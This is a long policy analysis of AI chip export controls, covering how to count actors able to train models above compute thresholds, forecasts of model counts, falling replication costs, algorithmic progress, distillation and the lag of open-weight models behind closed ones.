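Composite scores suit minerals and manufactured goods, where a loss shows up in prices and output. A government that restricts AI chips, however, usually wants to keep a rival from gaining an AI capability. Developers need the chips to train a model, which means adjusting its parameters (internal numbers) until it performs well. If many actors outside the control can already train a model to a given capability level (a fixed standard of performance), withholding more chips won't hold that capability back. The number of such actors is therefore a candidate measure of the chokepoint's strength.

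In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that restrictions on AI development become less feasible as training gets cheaper and more actors can afford it. A restriction aimed at a fixed capability level would have to cover smaller and smaller actors, and might one day have to include individuals. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

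### Models, developers and potential developers

A count of models overstates the number of actors because one company can train many. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. A FLOP, the unit of training computation, is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. Only 12 developers made those 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Seven of the developers were American, one was French, one was Saudi and three were Chinese, which is the relevant count for an American control aimed at China.

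A count of developers that have trained models at a capability level leaves out organisations that could but haven't. Landes and Posner counted rivals' idle capacity as well as their sales, and the same reasoning applies here. A Chinese internet company that uses 100,000 suitable chips to recommend videos could divert them to training if a control made that worthwhile. A count of potential developers would include this company, but is much harder to produce because it requires knowing who has access to chips, engineers and money.

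### Computation as a stand-in for capability

Models trained with more computation tend to do better on capability tests. Analysts can often estimate training computation from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Regulators have therefore used training computation to decide which models to cover. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's January 2025 rules set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

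A fixed amount of computation is a poor guide to capability over long periods, because better training methods get more out of it every year. Data quality also affects capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, whose developers carefully pruned and selected its training data. The model matched Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

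The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. A "likely" estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore covers a range from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶, which includes both thresholds.

When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training computation from its test scores. It checked this method on models whose computation was known and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. The method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would have wrongly placed it above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Besides the 33 models on the list, Epoch AI could not rule out another 22, though it believed they were below the threshold.

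### How Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They start with the total computation available for AI, which they consider easier to project than the number of models.

1. They project that total computation will grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of the growth in past training computation (6.3 times) and another researcher's forecast (3.4 times), with three times as much weight on the forecast.
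2. They assign 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.
3. They assume that the largest training run of the year takes between about 5 and 50 percent of the training computation. This fixes the size of the largest model.
4. They divide the training computation among models of different sizes. Each size class covers a factor of ten, and gets roughly ten times as much computation as the class below it.
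5. They draw models at random within each class until its computation is used up, then count the models above each threshold. They repeat the whole process 1,000 times.

Their figures for 2023 illustrate the fourth step. Training computation that year totaled 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, of which the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10²⁵. Models trained with between a tenth of Gemini Ultra's computation and its full amount used 90 percent of the total, enough for 2 models as large as Gemini Ultra or 24 models a tenth as large.

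The largest run's share of the year's training computation is the closest this method comes to counting actors. At 50 percent, at most two developers can train at that scale. At 5 percent, there is room for twenty if each trains only one such model. GPT-3 took 46 percent in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15 percent in 2022. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to reach the largest scale, so their forecasts give more weight to low shares than their tests on past years do.

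These limits don't apply directly to potential developers. In the forecast for 2025, training takes 40 percent of all AI computation, so a run that takes half of that uses 20 percent of the total. Up to five runs of that size would fit if companies used their chips for nothing else. Computation is also spread unevenly among companies, so there may be fewer than twenty developers even if the total is enough for twenty.

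In these forecasts, an industry with more competitors at the top can produce fewer models above a high threshold, because the largest run uses a smaller share of training compute. Suppose developers use 10²⁷ FLOP for training in a year. If the largest run uses 50 percent of that, it is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it uses 5 percent, it is 5 × 10²⁵, so no model passes 10²⁶, although many more pass 10²⁵.

Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a median of 81. These 90 percent ranges cover only uncertainty about the forecast's inputs. They don't account for models missing from the database, which includes only "notable" ones, such as those that set a record on a test, cost over $1 million to train or have many users.

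When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, all the observed counts fell within the method's 90 percent ranges. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, and the ranges are wide. For models above 10²³ FLOP in 2023, the range was 36 to 128 and the observed count was 54.

### Why Epoch AI's forecast is higher

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from companies' investment in the largest training run. It multiplies this by the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run, then draws the sizes of other models from their historical distribution. The table compares the two median forecasts of the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's forecasts are for the start of a year, so the table lists them under the end of the previous year.

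| By the end of | Kumar and Manning's method (90% range) | Investment method |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | not stated |
| 2029 | not forecast | 235 |

Both forecasts reach about 80 models, but a year apart. Different growth rates probably explain part of the gap. Epoch AI assumes that the largest run keeps growing by a factor of 4.6 a year until 2030. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, total computation grows more slowly and the share used for training drops in 2027, so training computation grows by a factor of only about 3.1 that year.

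The investment forecast also depends heavily on whether the AI boom lasts. Epoch AI expects 61 models by the start of 2030 if investment levels off after disappointing progress, and 528 if investors come to believe that AI will soon automate much of the economy.

Both forecasts probably undercount models far below the largest ones. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. As the largest models grow, 10²⁵ FLOP will become modest by comparison, and counts above that threshold will become less complete too.

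The count also depends on what is treated as a single model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But the list of 33 includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, and both are probably built on other large models, so the list may count some training runs twice.

### Absolute and frontier-relative thresholds

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold keeps rising because each model stays in the count once it is trained. A frontier-relative threshold moves with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that in each year from 2025 to 2028, a median of 14 to 16 new models will come within a factor of ten of the largest run. The 90 percent ranges for those years extend from 6 to 35.

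This forecast is steady largely because the method assumes that computation is divided in the same way every year, according to each model's size relative to the largest. If the leading companies pulled away from everyone else, the true number would fall, but the forecast would not reflect this.

Epoch AI expects fewer models near the frontier than Kumar and Manning do, about 11 a year by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 3 to 56. Epoch AI counts models trained with over 10 percent of the computation used in the largest run, while Kumar and Manning compare each new model with the largest one that already exists, so the threshold is lower for a model released in January than for one released in December.

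The aim of the control determines which threshold is more useful. If the worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon, the danger begins at a fixed capability level and doesn't shrink when other models improve. A government trying to preserve a lead would care more about how many rivals are near the frontier. Bernardi and colleagues think restrictions based on relative performance may remain feasible for longer, because they don't have to cover ever smaller actors. But these restrictions would stop covering a dangerous model once the frontier moved far enough past it.

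A frontier-relative count also requires knowing where the frontier is. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold for being within a factor of ten is therefore 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued for one year after Grok 4, the largest run would be 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the threshold should be 2.5 × 10²⁶. Models between the two thresholds would no longer count as near the frontier.

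### Estimating who could train

An analyst can start counting potential developers by finding out who has the chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could together perform the same number of operations per second. Companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

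Ownership of AI chips is highly concentrated. Epoch AI calculates from its ownership data that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, or about 1 million H100 equivalents, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026).

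But the companies that own AI chips aren't always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google rents out many of its own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates add up to 6.1 million, well under half of the world's running AI chips.

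The next step is to convert chips into training runs. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second at the precision often used in training. If it achieves 40 percent of that for 100 days, which is within the ranges that Epoch AI uses, it performs

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 30,000 chips, and one of 10²⁷ takes about 300,000. A developer needs many more, because it also runs experiments and serves customers. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that the final run takes less than half of research computing. If a developer can put a fifth of its chips into the final run, it needs about 150,000 chips to train at 10²⁶ FLOP and 1.5 million at 10²⁷.

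| Chip users, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | Developers possible at 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers possible at 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading American developers | 6.1 million | 5 | 2 |
| All Chinese companies | about 1 million | up to 6 | 0 |
| Everyone else | about 9 million | up to 60 | up to 6 |

The last two rows are upper limits. They assume the chips are divided into groups of exactly the right size, and that each group is connected well enough to train one model and has the engineers, data and electricity it needs. Most of the chips in the last row belong to American companies, so they are within reach of an American control.

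The Chinese row shows why potential developers matter. No Chinese model on the mid-2025 list was above 10²⁶ FLOP, but by the end of that year Chinese companies owned enough chips for up to six developers to train at that level. The result for 10²⁷ depends on what share of its chips a developer can put into the final run. If it could use all of them, Chinese companies would have enough for three such runs at once. A government that pooled the country's chips for a single project could come close to using all of them for the final run.

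The table is missing some Chinese computing power because the ownership data exclude smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. The American restriction of November 2026 is meant to close off access to chips rented abroad. The table may also overstate the computing power of Chinese-owned chips, because many are Huawei's, which may perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest.

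Any such table goes out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is about twice what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

### Undisclosed and further training

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. A company can also train a model and never release it, and neither forecast would count that model.

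Legal registers may have the same gap. In August 2026 the European Commission confirmed that its AI Office had sent information requests to more than 30 model providers (Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026). The Commission didn't publish the full list. The AI Act's duties apply to models placed on the European market, and its definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu points out that the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 were still in internal testing, so it is unclear whether the duties covered them.

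A count of large training runs can also miss abilities added by further training. A company can train a finished model to reason through problems, write software or operate a computer, using much less computation than the original run. Treating DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model is reasonable for counting large runs, but it leaves out R1's additional abilities. If a different company had done the further training, the count would leave out that company too. California's AI safety law, SB 53, adds the computation from retraining to a model's total, according to Huxiu. That helps when the added computation is large, but not when a small amount of further training adds an important ability.

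### Developers that depend on the same supplier

A count of twelve developers overstates the number of independent sources of a capability if one government can stop them all. Stanford HAI finds that Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power and that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Developers that depend on these two companies are in a similar position to magnet makers in different countries that all buy their metal from China. To judge the strength of a control on chips, an analyst should ask how many developers could still train if Nvidia and TSMC stopped supplying them.

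A control may not reduce the number of actors able to train at today's level, because chips that developers already own keep working after it begins, as SMIC's machines did. It mainly prevents developers from reaching higher levels later. China also has a growing alternative in Huawei, which by the end of 2025 had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese developer that trains on Huawei's chips is more independent than a French developer that trains on Nvidia's.

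### Access without training

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Releasing one gives its abilities to people who could never afford to train it, but doesn't change the number of actors able to train. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with access to a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Theft and leaks also spread a model's abilities without adding actors able to train. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to selected researchers.

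A single outside developer that releases its model's parameters can defeat a control meant to keep a fixed capability from everyone outside a coalition, even though a count of one looks like a strong chokepoint. The control can still limit how widely the capability is used after a release, because running a model for millions of users takes many chips. It can also help preserve a lead, because downloading a model doesn't give a country the means to train the next one.

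### What a count based on test results would need

Counting the developers whose models reach a certain test score would measure capability more directly than using a computation threshold, which misses gains from further training and better methods. Counts by computation already rely partly on test results, since Epoch AI infers the computation of some closed models from their scores.

An analyst could choose a score on a capability index and count the developers whose models have passed it. The index would need a fixed set of tests that stays difficult enough to separate strong models from weak ones for several years. Individual tests often become too easy sooner than that, so it makes sense to combine many, as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

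Testers would have to test all the models under the same conditions, because a model that spends longer reasoning or has access to tools can score higher with no change in its training. They would also need access to unreleased models, and would have to keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train on the answers. Finally, they would have to find out who trained each model, because a company that lightly modifies someone else's open-weight model may reach the same score without being able to train such a model from scratch.

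Test results can show only which organisations have reached a capability level. To estimate which others could reach it, an analyst would have to divide each organisation's available computing power by the amount the level requires with current methods, and that amount keeps falling.

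## How the cost of replicating an AI capability falls

The cost of training a model to a fixed capability level falls for two reasons. Developers find better methods and data, so they need less computation, and chips improve, so each dollar buys more of it. A cost-to-replicate curve combines the two:

C(t) = C0 / (h × a)^t

In this formula, C0 is the first developer's cost, and C(t) is the cost of reaching the same level t years later. The factor h is how much the computation a dollar buys grows each year, and the factor a is how much the computation needed falls each year.

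The value of h is about 1.4. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses 1.38, which excludes one-time gains from chips that calculate with fewer digits. The value of a is much less certain. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, but several other estimates are close to 3.

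### When the cost passes $10 million, $1 million and $100,000

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on the final training run of a model at the start of 2027, which is roughly where Cottier and colleagues' trend puts the most expensive model. If a is 10, the cost of matching it falls 14-fold a year, to $71 million after one year and $5 million after two. The time until the cost falls to a budget B is

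t = log(C0/B) / log(h × a)

| Yearly fall in computation needed (a) | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | September 2028 | August 2029 | June 2030 |
| 5 | May 2029 | July 2030 | September 2031 |
| 3 | March 2030 | October 2031 | June 2033 |
| 1.5 | March 2033 | April 2036 | May 2039 |

If *a* is 5 instead of 10, the cost of replication falls to $10 million about seven months later and to $100,000 fifteen months later. If *a* is 1.5 instead of 3, the delays are three years and six years. An error in *a* therefore matters most if progress is slow.

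To estimate from the curve how many organisations could replicate the capability, an analyst needs to know how many have budgets of each size. As an invented example, suppose that five organisations outside the control can spend $1 billion on a training run, and that the number rises fivefold each time the budget falls tenfold. Then 25 can spend $100 million and 125 can spend $10 million.

| Start of | a = 10 | a = 5 | a = 3 | a = 1.5 |
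|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2028 | 32 | 19 | 14 | 8 |
| 2029 | 200 | 76 | 37 | 14 |
| 2030 | 1,270 | 296 | 101 | 24 |

This method starts from a budget, whereas the forecasts of model counts start from the world's computation or the leading companies' investment. It assumes that budgets stay the same and that anyone with the money can get chips, which chip controls are meant to prevent.

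### Wider access and better performance at the top

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives some early examples of falling prices. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. These examples imply that h × a was about 3.8 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, slightly below the 4.2 that results when a is 3.

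Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of the same improvement. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every actor gets better performance for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and can keep their lead while older capabilities spread. A government that wants to deny a rival a fixed capability has to overcome the access effect, but if it only wants to stay ahead, the performance effect helps its own developers as well as the rival's.

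The leaders lose this advantage when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leader had almost no room to improve and later entrants could catch up. In financial trading, by contrast, a tiny advantage over competitors can be worth a lot.

### Scharre's projection for actors without advanced chips

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024) assumes that computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and that the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every 8.4 months. Each year, computation per dollar therefore grows by a factor (h) of about 1.4, and the computation needed falls by a factor (a) of about 2.7. Under these assumptions, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 falls from $50 million in 2022 to $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

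A fixed amount of computation gets cheaper much more slowly than a fixed level of capability, because only hardware improvements reduce its cost. Scharre projected that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $155 million in 2024 and $30 million in 2029, but that matching the 2024 model's capability would cost less than $1 million by 2028.

Scharre also considered actors that can't buy any chip better than those of 2020. To keep pace with the frontier, they would have to pay about four times as much as others in 2024 and ten times as much by 2027. If they can't pay more, they have to wait for better methods to make up the difference. With a cost penalty p, the wait is

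log p / log a

A tenfold penalty means a wait of 2.3 years when a is 2.7, which is consistent with Scharre's conclusion that these actors would trail by two to three years. If a is 10, the wait is one year. The faster methods improve, the less time a chip control delays these actors from reaching a fixed capability.

Some of Scharre's cost figures for actors who can't benefit from better chips are too low. Scharre projects that matching a 2026 frontier model would cost them over $10 billion at first and about $50 million by 2030, and attributes the whole fall to better methods. At the stated rate, four years of better methods would cut the cost by a factor of 52, to about $190 million. The cost falls to $50 million if these actors also benefit from better chips, which the scenario rules out.

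By late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American models, much less than the two to three years Scharre projected. That projection assumed "maximally effective" controls, but Chinese companies still smuggled chips, rented them abroad and bought Huawei's. About 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The short lag therefore doesn't refute Scharre's reasoning about a complete cutoff, but it makes the projection a poor guide to what real controls achieved.

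The projected fall in the cost of matching GPT-4 is harder to check. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of Scharre's figure for GPT-4. On some tests, R1 performed about as well as o1, an OpenAI model that is later and stronger than GPT-4. These results are consistent with a rapid fall in cost, but they don't show how little computation a developer would have needed just to match GPT-4.

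### Estimating how fast methods improve

Researchers can estimate how quickly the computation needed for an AI capability falls by choosing a capability level and comparing the computation used by models that reach it over time. With few models, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. If that pace continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

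The other approach is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to computation and release date. Such models often assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is false and that correcting it could change the estimates greatly.

The table lists several estimates of a and the time each implies for a hundredfold fall in cost if h is 1.4. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest estimate, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the AI safety organisation MIRI, gives the highest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models across many tests.

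| Estimate | a | Years for a hundredfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 3 | 3.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4 to 8 | 2.7 to 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | 10 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, expected for the next year | 20 | 1.4 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach holds the training data and model size fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. Epoch AI's best guess includes those gains and covers further training after the main run. MIRI's figure is for catching up with a level someone has already reached, which is the quantity needed for the curve, but its 80 percent interval runs from 2 to 200.

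Gains in test scores may also overstate real progress, because developers can tune models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI thinks this should lower the estimates slightly.

### The dispute over scale

The curve assumes that *a* is the same for large and small training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements of that period and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. They estimate that other improvements contributed less than another tenfold gain.

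The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects gave a gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain from using them together was 7.9.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that work better at larger scale. The most important is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In these experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's summary. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the larger runs of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7, and all other improvements together contributed about 2.6.

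If this is right, a developer limited to small runs gains much less from published advances than a large company. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency doubled every 7 months for developers whose computation grew with the industry's, but only every 13 months for one that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That lowers *a* from about 3.3 to 1.9, close to the halving in the worked example.

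But 10¹⁸ FLOP is far smaller than any run in that example. At Scharre's 2024 prices, even $100,000 buys about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Followers in the example should therefore lose less efficiency from training at a smaller scale than Forethought's comparison suggests.

A more serious problem is that past estimates of *a* could be too high for copying today's models, unless someone discovers another advance as important as the transformer. A developer that copies a 2027 model already uses a transformer, so it can't gain by switching to one again. Gundlach and colleagues found that changes to transformers since 2017 brought only modest gains, which hardly grew with scale.

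Epoch AI objects that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, so applying their results at 10²³ FLOP means extrapolating by at least five orders of magnitude. It also objects that they didn't test improvements in data or further training. In the year before Epoch AI's article, models improved without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Developers now filter their data heavily and generate some of it with other models. If better data drives most of the progress, a follower may be able to benefit from it at a much smaller scale.

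### The rising cost of the newest models

The cost of training the newest models is rising, even as the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that were among the ten largest by training computation when they came out. The cost of the final training run grew 2.4 times a year between 2016 and 2023, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive at $40 million, followed by Gemini Ultra at $30 million.

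Later evidence suggests that spending is still growing quickly but doesn't include a new estimate of the cost of a single training run. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, still cite Cottier and colleagues for the growth in cost at the frontier. According to a late-2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year, but that spending covers much more than final training runs.

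Rising spending by the leaders and falling replication costs together determine how far a follower trails. Suppose the leader's spending grows by a factor g each year, and the follower always spends 1/k as much. The follower then reaches each level later than the leader by

log k / log(g × h × a)

If g is 2.4 and the leader spends ten times as much as the follower, the lag is about 8 months when a is 10 and 12 months when a is 3. Because the lag is constant, it doesn't reflect the growing difference in spending. If the leader spends $1 billion and the follower $100 million, the difference is $900 million, and a year later it is nearly $2.2 billion.

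### Research, staff and data

Developers pay for more than the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run alone. For the four models they studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total cost, counting the company shares they received as pay.

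These ranges show how much a follower's total cost can exceed the cost on the curve. If the final training run costs $10 million, the total for computing is between $12 million and $40 million. Adding staff brings the total to between $17 million and $78 million. Data can add much more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error.

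Staff costs don't fall at the same rate as the cost of computation. Ten researchers at Cottier and colleagues' median pay of $330,000 cost $3.3 million a year. Even when the cost of the final training run falls to $100,000, not everyone with $100,000 will be able to replicate the model.

Cottier and colleagues' figure of $40 million for GPT-4 covers only electricity and the value the chips lost during the training run. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Renting typically costs about twice as much as electricity and depreciation, so a follower able to rent might have paid around $80 million. A control that stops a target from renting chips abroad can therefore raise its upfront cost tenfold, although the target can reuse the chips it buys.

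The first developer pays to find out what works. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a repeated cycle in which a leading company makes an advance and others identify the important parts and reproduce them. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies released their own within months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times its estimate for DeepSeek's R1.

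Followers still have to do research, though. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final runs. Leading companies also learn from their followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

### Learning from another model's outputs

A follower can save computation by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a method often called distillation. The stronger model's developer has already paid to produce the ability, so the follower pays only to collect examples and train on them. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using Claude's answers in this way.

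The savings can be very large for a narrow skill. For a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI guesses that a follower needs several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. DeepSeek's use of R1 to train smaller models illustrates the limits. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition test. Of the models that learned from it, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent.

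In the lag formula, a fourfold saving has the same effect as a budget four times as large. The follower with a tenth of the leader's budget then trails by about 3 months instead of 8 if a is 10, or by 5 months instead of 12 if a is 3. Some estimates of a already include such savings, because they count the computation for the smaller model but not the computation its teacher needed. Adding a separate saving to one of those estimates counts part of the saving twice.

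A follower can't overtake a stronger model just by learning from its outputs, and it needs access to that model to learn from them at all. In June 2026 the American government required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it temporarily withdrew both models worldwide, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. If leaders keep their best models private, followers must learn from weaker ones or do more of the training themselves.

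### How far open-weight models trail

When a developer releases an open-weight model, the cost of obtaining its capability drops suddenly for everyone else, because they pay only to run it. Releases also become more likely as training costs fall, because more organisations can afford to train a model and give it away. Scharre gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose first version cost $600,000 to train.

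*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay before such a release. It counts the days since a public closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

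*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 19 days later, which probably explains part of the difference from Raschka's figure.

The measured lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on the tests used. In May 2026 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since the start of the year, shorter than its later figure for cybersecurity. But CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 lagged less in cybersecurity than overall. It rated the model as similar to a closed model from February 2026 in cybersecurity, and to one from December 2025 overall.

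Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like the same February model on narrow cybersecurity tasks, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it performed like a model from November 2025, a lag of seven months. The lag also seems to depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to them.

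All these lags are backward-looking, so, like the gap in lithography, they don't measure how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

A lag depends on when a capability actually became available, so it includes delays caused by shortages of chips and staff and by developers' decisions about whether to publish. That date can't be worked out from the training cost, because an organisation that can afford to train a model may choose not to, or may keep the result private. However, a short lag doesn't mean that many actors could have trained the model, since a single developer that publishes its work can keep the lag at three months even if nobody else could afford the training.

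The cost curve can be used to estimate how long replication would take if open releases stopped. In the worked example, an organisation with $10 million for a final training run would have to wait 21 months to match the $1 billion model if *a* is 10, and more than three years if *a* is 3. With open releases, it might wait only a few months. Scharre therefore argues that controls on computing will work better alongside controls on trained models.
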